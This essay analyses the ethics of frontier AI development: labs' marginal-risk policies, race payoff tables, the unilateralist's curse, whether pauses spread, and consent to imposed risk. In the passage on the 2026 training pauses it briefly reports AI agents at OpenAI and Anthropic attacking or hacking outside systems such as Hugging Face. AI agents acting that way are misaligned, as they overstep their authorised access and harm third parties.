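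Anthropic's policy permits this reasoning, with conditions. If the company judges that the risk from the whole industry is high, but goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk (their marginal risk), its Risk Report must compare its models and safeguards with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its judgement. The report must also describe the benefits of continuing and what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. The chief executive and another senior official normally approve the report. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also explicitly approve it. Anthropic also promises to say when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if it considers their marginal risk small.

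Three of the policy's commitments depend on competitors. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
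| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation that matters most to the argument for taking part. In cases the table does not cover, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The commitment to match careful competitors also applies only once all of them are careful, so if every company made only that promise, none would have to go first.

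OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The last condition is easy to meet if the other developer's safeguards are very weak, so most of the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement of how much the adjustment would add to the overall risk (the marginal risk).

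This clause may change. OpenAI said on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company was still using the existing version on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

Other companies have used similar reasoning. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its decision to adopt its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. In its framework from the same month, Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that gave criminals nothing new would not cross them. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's move away from unilateral commitments as an excuse to weaken their own.

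### How small marginal risks leave a large total

Suppose five companies each sell a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon. The terrorist needs only one model and has a 10% chance of succeeding with any of them. If one company withdrew its model, he would use another, so each company can truthfully say that its marginal risk is zero. But if all five withdrew their models, the risk would fall by 10 percentage points.

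The total risk can also rise step by step. If each company's rule lets it add half a point to the existing risk, and it counts its rivals' latest models as part of that existing risk, 20 releases can add 10 points without any company breaking its rule.

A race between two developers has a similar structure. In the invented example below, each can go slowly or fast. The example follows Anthropic's argument that slowing down alone makes things worse, so the risk is higher when only one goes fast than when both do. Each developer loses 1 for every percentage point of risk, and a developer that goes fast alone gains 30 from its commercial lead.

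| Developer A | Developer B | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 5% | −5 | −5 |
| Slow | Fast | 25% | −25 | +5 |
| Fast | Slow | 25% | +5 | −25 |
| Fast | Fast | 20% | −20 | −20 |

Imagine first that both companies care only about preventing a catastrophe. If A is sure that B will go fast, A should go fast too, because the risk is 20% if both go fast and 25% if only B does. B can reason in the same way, so they end up with a 20% risk when going slowly together would have made it 5%, even though neither has misjudged its own marginal effect. But if A thinks there is a probability q that B will go slowly, the risk in percent is 25 − 20q if A goes slowly and 20 + 5q if it goes fast. With these numbers, going slowly is safer whenever q is above 20%, so A should go fast only if it is more than 80% confident that B will too.

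With the commercial lead included, A does better by going fast whether B goes slowly (+5 against −5) or fast (−20 against −25), so A would not slow down even if it trusted B completely. A government could change this by fining any company that goes fast. A fine of more than 10 would make going slowly the better choice whatever the other company did. This gives a developer that would like to slow down one reason to ask for regulation of the whole industry.

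### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers that want only what is best for everyone can release too much. Bostrom and colleagues consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everybody. Each member estimates the action's value and goes ahead if the estimate is positive, so the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for the whole group. They call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that several people estimate the value of one option, rather than one person estimating the values of several.

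Suppose that releasing a certain model truly has a value of −1, and that each developer's estimate contains an independent error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A developer releases wrongly if its error is greater than 1, which happens about 16% of the time. With N developers, the chance that at least one releases wrongly is

1 − 0.84ᴺ

or about 58% for five developers and 82% for ten. Nobody in this example is biased or greedy. If commercial hopes added 0.5 to every estimate, the chance for five developers would rise to 84%. Real developers read much of the same research, so their errors are not independent, and this brings the figure back down towards that for a single developer.

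The unilateralist's curse gives some support to the claim that others will build a dangerous technology anyway, since it takes only one optimist to build it. It also gives a company considering joining the race a reason to doubt its own judgment. If many people could have started such a company and most thought it a bad idea, the founders may be the ones who misjudged it most.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that members of such a group become less willing to act alone. Members could share their evidence, or each could require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, the best threshold for a group of four is an estimated value of 1 instead of 0. If the true value is −1, using the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody wrongly acts from about 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, somebody will still act 94% of the time.

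Members can also defer to the group by following existing laws, holding a vote, or imagining how a vote would go. A majority vote among the five developers would approve the bad release only about 3% of the time. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974 when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where scientists agreed on safety guidelines.

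This remedy is less promising among commercial rivals. If one of the five developers votes but ignores the result, the chance of a wrong release goes back up to at least 16%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss a similar case where one of five countries intends to go ahead whatever the others decide. They suggest that it might be fair to exclude that country from the vote, but doing so would not stop it from going ahead. A vote among frontier developers would also leave out those who had thought the technology too dangerous to develop, so the voters would be more optimistic than informed people in general. Nor can competitors freely agree to slow down. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

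The same problem can prevent a good joint decision. Suppose that a pause by all five developers would have a value of +1 but would fail if any of them refused. With the same errors as before, there is about a 58% chance that at least one would wrongly refuse. A voluntary pause therefore needs either very good evidence or some way to continue without a developer that refuses.

### Whether a pause would move anyone else

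Karnofsky doubts that a company that paused on unclear evidence would persuade many governments. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

Some critics expect a pause to have a much larger effect. They argue that if a company gave up billions of dollars because it feared causing human extinction, employees of other companies and the public would take the danger far more seriously. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, makes a related argument about countries. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the offer to negotiate was serious. If China still seemed determined to race, he would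 resume research, but as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The payoff table shows how people who agree about everything else can reach opposite conclusions about pausing because they disagree about how rivals would react. Suppose both companies care only about the risk, and A thinks there is a 10% chance that B will go slowly. If A goes fast, the risk is 20.5%. If A pauses and B's chance of going slowly stays at 10%, the risk is 23%, but if the pause raises that chance to 30%, the risk falls to 19%. A should therefore pause if it expects the pause to raise B's chance above 22.5%.

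They also disagree about how much time is needed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. In his view, a pause by one company would be useful mainly because it might help bring about such an agreement.

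There are historical examples on both sides of this argument. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for other countries, and an international ban followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly built up a huge weapons programme. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same, but the Americans kept testing, and he resumed in February 1987. AI companies differ from these governments in many ways. For example, their employees can leave for a competitor, and their rivals can be subject to the same national laws.

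The training pauses of summer 2026 are weak evidence that one company influences another. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August after its agents attacked Hugging Face. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic paused some of its training for several weeks after incidents disclosed in late July. Both companies were reacting to their own failures, and Anthropic did not reveal its pause until about 1 September. By then it had resumed most of the work, according to Axios.

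There is better evidence that many people in the industry would slow down if others did. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for both joint action by the leading companies and government intervention. Signing a letter requires a company to give up nothing, but in the payoff table, even a modest chance that the rival will slow down can make slowing down worthwhile.

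Less demanding steps that one company takes alone do seem to spread. Other companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. Anthropic has also begun to admit outside evaluators, and Amodei says that a White House accord called for similar steps across the industry. The accord may have had other causes, and admitting evaluators does not require a company to stop training.

Anthropic's decision to delay its next main training run until January is a better test because it is public and expensive, but it is too recent to show much. Mills reported in November that OpenAI had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, but OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to do so after the July attack. Karnofsky's doubts will look less convincing if Anthropic's competitors also postpone training in the next few months without new incidents to explain it, and more convincing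 if they use the time to catch up.

Rivals also need to be able to check what a company has stopped doing. A developer that withholds a model from the public but uses it to build a stronger successor is still competing. Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down. A company could announce a pause of fixed length, let outside evaluators confirm it, and promise to extend it if named competitors joined. If none did, the company would have lost a few months and learnt something about its rivals, though they might not take such a short pause seriously.

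## Imposing risk on people who have not consented

A developer that weighs expected harms against expected benefits usually adds them up across everyone. Even if its estimates are right, the total does not show whether the people put at risk are also the ones who benefit, or whether anyone asked for their consent. Many philosophers who reject consequentialism think both questions matter in themselves. On their view, a developer can wrong people by releasing a system even if the release does more good than harm.

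### The driver who asks first

Häggström imagines riding in a taxi with two close family members. A bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing all four people in the car, so any sane passenger would refuse.

He compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was about to release GPT-5 in August 2025, and notes three differences:

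- The passengers know the probability of a crash, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a new model will cause a catastrophe.
- The stakes are far greater with the model, which could do much more good than saving five minutes but might kill eight billion people.
- The driver asks the people he would endanger. Altman had asked very few of them, or perhaps none.

Häggström thinks all of these give Altman even more reason for restraint than the driver has. The difference in stakes supports restraint less clearly than Häggström suggests, because larger benefits also count in favour of a release.

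The taxi example also doesn't show why consent matters, because jumping to save five minutes would be wrong by any method. If each passenger has 40 years left to live, a 1% chance of death shortens each one's expected life by about 146 days. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack, and that reaching the hospital sooner would raise her chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Jumping would then prevent 0.10 deaths on average and cause 0.04, lowering the expected number of deaths by about 0.06. A driver who only counted deaths would jump even if the other passengers refused. Anyone who thinks he should respect their refusal needs a reason that doesn't depend on the expected number of deaths.

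Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied this and found it very unlikely, though they still called further work "highly desirable". The project was secret, so the public had no say in whether the test went ahead.

### A right not to be put at risk

One alternative to weighing starts from rights. If people have a right not to be killed, they may also have a right not to be endangered. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how large the chance of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it is also a violation. If any chance were enough, driving through a town would violate the rights of the people who live there. Counting only chances above some threshold would solve this, but Nozick saw no basis for a threshold in a tradition where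 stealing even a penny violates someone's rights.

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson (2004) accepts a right not to be put at risk but allows other considerations to override it. He develops a rule, step by step, for when they do.

| A person may be put at risk only if | Problem |
|---|---|
| The total benefits outweigh the risk | A factory's neighbours breathe its pollution while the rest of the country gets most of the profit |
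| She gains more than she risks | Strangers' driving does nothing for her, so she could stop all traffic |
| As above, or she gains from a system in which several people face the same risk | Drivers can accept one another's driving, but people cannot exchange different kinds of risk |
| The risk is part of a social system that works to her advantage | An upper class could leave all the dangerous jobs to a lower class that barely gains from belonging to society |
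| The system is also fair | People may disagree about what is fair |

The last rule is Hansson's own proposal, which he calls preliminary. Under it, a developer has to show that the risk is worth taking overall and also give a reason for exposing each particular person to it.

In the worked example, suppose that p, the chance that the tests missed a danger, is 2%. Only the developer and its customers benefit from full release, but other people bear half of any losses.

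| | Developer and customers | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the tests are right | +100 | 0 | +100 |
| Value if the tests missed a danger | −500 | −500 | −1,000 |
| Expected value at p = 2% | +88 | −10 | +78 |
| Expected value if the first group pays the second 20 when the tests are right | +68.4 | +9.6 | +78 |

A developer that weighs only the total would be indifferent to the payment. By Hansson's rule, the payment could make the release acceptable, because everyone else would then gain too. They might also gain in other ways, such as from medicines that customers develop with the model, but the developer would have to show this. It would also have to show that 9.6 is a fair share, and Hansson gives no formula for that.

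### Prospects beforehand and outcomes afterwards

Under the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism, an act is permissible only if it follows from a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare the strongest complaint that any one person has against each option, instead of adding up everyone's complaints. Scanlon imagines a television worker who is receiving painful electric shocks and can be freed only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. The viewers' annoyance does not justify leaving him there, however many millions are watching.

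This test becomes harder to apply when nobody knows who will suffer. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka in which a government can stop a deadly pathogen in two ways. The first would cause a Florida man, Bob Johnson, to lose his leg. The second would expose 40 million Californians to a dust cloud that will kill exactly one of them, and nobody can tell who it will be. Suppose death is ten times as bad as losing a leg.

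| How to judge complaints | Bob's complaint | Strongest Californian complaint | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By each person's prospects beforehand | 1 | 10 ÷ 40 million = 0.00000025 | California |
| By the outcomes afterwards | 1 | 10 | Florida |

Philosophers call these the ex ante and ex post views. The ex ante view discounts the harm of death by each Californian's tiny chance of dying. The ex post view gives full weight to the complaint of whoever dies, because someone certainly will. If the Californians instead faced independent risks of one in 40 million, there would be a 63% chance of at least one death and a 26% chance of at least two. The strongest complaint on the ex post view would then be worth about 6.3, still more than Bob's.

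The ex ante view fits the way people accept small risks when they cross the road or cook with gas. It also protects people from bearing a large risk alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares giving one person a 90% chance of death with giving a hundred people a 1% chance each. The ex ante view favours the second option, even though it has more expected deaths (1 rather than 0.9). But *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that this view cannot explain why victims of useful but risky activities deserve compensation.

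The ex post view explains this more easily, but it may forbid too much, including air travel, which will eventually kill someone on the ground. No passenger's convenience is as important as that person's life. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen finds problems with both views and proposes counting both the harms that occur and the risks that people have to live with. Steuwer would ask whether the victim's identity is already settled. If the dust will kill the one Californian with a particular gene, that person faces certain death, even if nobody knows who it is, and the government should choose Florida. If a random process will pick the victim, the government may choose California.

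The two views also have different implications for AI risks. In the earlier example, a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, or 8,000 people on average. Now imagine a second model that criminals will certainly use to kill 8,000 people at random. Each person has a one-in-a-million chance of dying in both cases, so the cases are equivalent on the ex ante view. On the ex post view, the random killings are far worse, because some people will certainly have the strongest possible complaint. Many people would instead consider the extinction risk worse, since humanity could recover from 8,000 deaths but not from extinction. A contractualist who agrees with them has to explain what is wrong with extinction beyond the complaints of those who die.

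### When everyone has a veto

Requiring everyone's permission would block many ordinary activities, even though it looks like the simplest way to respect people. If each person could veto any risk to herself, one resident could stop her neighbours from driving, and they could stop her from heating her house with coal. Hansson calls the result "a society of stalemates". Most engineering projects would also be impossible. If a majority could consent for everyone, people would still be exposed to risks they had not accepted. A vote in which 60% of humanity accepted a risk would impose it on the other 3.2 billion people.

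Some philosophers ask what people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. John Rawls thought they would use maximin, while the economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise expected value. Suppose the two groups in the table above are equally large and the first does not compensate the second. Someone who reasoned like Harsanyi would accept the release, because the average of +88 and −10 is 39. Someone who reasoned like Rawls would reject it, because the worst outcome is −10. Appealing to hypothetical consent therefore leads back to the dispute between expected value and maximin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that hypothetical consent helps with real risks at all.

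Häggström also rejects a universal veto, but he thinks AI companies still need collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. When he wrote in 2025, neither condition held. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that data centres had become prominent in major American races by October 2026. But few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and a voter who sees no difference between the parties on an issue cannot use her vote to decide it. Elections also leave out children and foreigners. People who lose an ordinary vote can try to reverse it at the next election, which they could not do after an irreversible catastrophe.

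Regulation can give the public some control between elections. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also argue that regulators have better incentives, because much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. American nuclear regulators have consulted the public on limits on acceptable risk. A model can affect people everywhere, but a national regulator answers to only one country's government.

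Compensation works well for losses that money can repair, such as those from fraud. But the dead cannot receive it, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be nobody left to pay or receive it. A developer could instead share its gains in advance, as in the table. None of these measures amounts to consent, but Hansson's rule does not require them to. They can help make a system of risk-taking fair even for people who never agreed to it.

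### What a poll can show

Ortutay and Sanders report that 64% of US adults think AI is developing too fast, 27% think the pace is about right and 8% think it is too slow. The figures come from a poll that the research centre AP-NORC published in October 2026. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said it about competing with China.

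An earlier survey found almost the same majority. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said it was too slow and 16% were not sure.

Respondents to these polls gave opinions about the general pace of AI, so the results do not show that the public has refused a particular release, and the opposite results would not show consent. Nobody told respondents how likely a particular model was to cause harm, or asked them to accept that risk in exchange for stated benefits. A respondent can worry about losing her job and have no view on whether OpenAI should release its next model. She also cannot accept a risk on behalf of her neighbour, let alone someone in another country, by answering a poll.

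The polls are better evidence against a claim that people tacitly accept the risks of AI by using it. People can use a product and still want its makers to slow down, just as commuters who drive to work may want lower speed limits. A developer that cites the popularity of its models as consent would have to explain why most Americans say AI is moving too fast.

### Who sets the limit

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, defined his "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2%. Separately, he estimated a chance of about 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and a chance at least as high that it would help to save humanity. He favoured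 going ahead with "extreme caution".

Häggström declines to name a limit, but says it is well below the current level of risk. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a model. His point that risks accumulate over many releases also applies to Aaronson's 2%.

A personal limit raises a further problem when everyone faces the same risk. Suppose five people would accept a chance of extinction of up to 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% respectively. The limit is 0.001% if all of them must agree, 0.1% if a majority decides, and 5% if any one of them can build the technology alone. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that better information would not solve it, because these people may agree about the danger and differ only in how much of it they would accept.

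Other industries have public limits. Koessler and colleagues collected several, including these:

| Activity | Risk | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public, per plant per year | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000, broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| UK transport of dangerous substances | An accident that kills 1,000 people, per year | Unacceptable at 1 in 10,000, acceptable at 1 in a million |
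| Swiss fixed installations and tunnels | An accident that kills 1,000 people, per year | Unacceptable at 1 in a billion, acceptable at 1 in 100 billion |

In many industries, operators whose risk falls between two such limits have to keep reducing it until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

If Aaronson's 2% were spread evenly over ten years, each person would face a 0.2% chance of dying from AI each year. That is 20 times the level that British regulators consider unacceptable near a nuclear plant. A defender of the 2% can answer that AI, unlike a nuclear plant, could cure most diseases or protect humanity from other disasters, but the size of those benefits does not explain why one person's judgement should settle the matter for everybody.

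AI regulators could not simply copy an existing limit, since the British and Swiss limits for an accident of the same size differ by a factor of 100,000. Most regulators seem to have borrowed their figures from other industries or countries, and some looked at risks people already take, such as driving. Few have compared costs and benefits systematically. Maritime regulators did, using airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation provides for each death it risks. Koessler and colleagues point out that an AI company's revenue would leave out many of its benefits, such as basic scientific discoveries.

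### When moral theories disagree

A regulator or developer may also be unsure which moral theory to apply. *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) illustrates this with a government deciding on a pandemic lockdown. The government gives 30% credence to utilitarianism, 50% to a theory that puts the most vulnerable first and 20% to a libertarian theory. The table gives van de Poel's illustrative scores for each option.

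| Option | Utilitarian (30%) | Most vulnerable first (50%) | Libertarian (20%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

With the same moral beliefs, the government can reach three different decisions depending on how it combines the theories. It chooses a full lockdown if it uses the weighted average or follows the theory with the most credence. It chooses a partial lockdown if it uses only each theory's ranking of the options, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third. If it applies maximin to the scores, it chooses no lockdown.

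Van de Poel objects that nobody knows how to put different moral theories' scores on one scale. He also thinks that people who impose a risk owe others a moral reason for it, and that a calculated score is not one. He proposes that decision-makers treat the theories as sources of reasons that can complement one another, and look for a decision that fits those reasons together. They could imagine the different ways a decision might turn out and ask whether they could defend it in each case. Their moral uncertainty may also be a reason to choose something they can adjust later.

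In the worked example, this approach gives a developer a reason to choose restricted release even at p = 2%, where full release has the higher expected value. The developer could tell outsiders that it gave up some benefits to protect them from the largest losses, and that it can still change course. The approach is less helpful when every option has an outcome that is unacceptable under some credible theory. Van de Poel accepts that a decision-maker who must choose may then have to look for the least unacceptable outcome, which requires some way of comparing outcomes.

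### Utilitarian values at AI companies

Some critics think that even careful developers would count the wrong things. *Suicidal Compassion*, a guest commentary published by AI Frontiers in September 2026, argues that utilitarians have far more influence at AI companies than among the public. Its concern is total utilitarianism, which aims to maximise total wellbeing and gives no special weight to human beings. If AI systems could feel more pleasure than people while using fewer resources, this theory might favour replacing humanity with them. The commentary calls it "profoundly undemocratic" to let a view that most people reject guide such a powerful technology.

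As evidence, the commentary cites influential staff with roots in effective altruism. It also cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. This is one person's estimate, and it does not show how executives decide. Many people in effective altruism are not total utilitarians, and some joined AI companies to prevent extinction. The commentary says that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse extinction, but that they might accept a higher risk of it for the sake of a much better future for AI systems.

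This complaint is about values, so changing the procedure might not answer it. A developer could calculate expected value while counting only people alive today, and a utilitarian company could submit its plans to a public vote. Companies whose values perfectly matched the public's could still expose people to serious risks without asking them or sharing the benefits. Replacing utilitarian staff would not prevent this, but an outside body with the power to stop a release would limit what a company could do, whatever its staff believed.

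A utilitarian can answer that impartiality protects the people whom companies are most likely to ignore. In the example of the two groups, a utilitarian must count everyone else's losses as fully as those of customers and shareholders. She also has good reasons to respect public decisions. Developers misjudge risks in their own favour, people resist technologies that others force on them, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems feel anything. Extinction would make mistakes about any of this impossible to correct. So a utilitarian can support firm rules about consent and democratic control, much as rule-consequentialists support keeping promises.

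Critics may reply that this support lasts only as long as the calculation favours it. AI Frontiers describes a hypothetical case in which the public votes to keep humans in control of society, but utilitarians release AI systems anyway because they expect those systems to govern better. A utilitarian who distrusted her own judgement would obey the vote, but one who was confident enough might not. That is a good reason not to let any one company make such decisions.

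The commentary's remedies also have problems. It suggests that once AI can do more of the research, the government might block the influence of utilitarians inside the companies. Officials would then be deciding which moral views developers may act on, and they could use the same power against other views. The commentary also recommends Eigenism, the theory that people should care more about those they are more closely connected to. Few members of the public have chosen that theory either. Eigenism would also let a developer in California give less weight to strangers abroad, who would face many of the same risks and have no vote in American elections.
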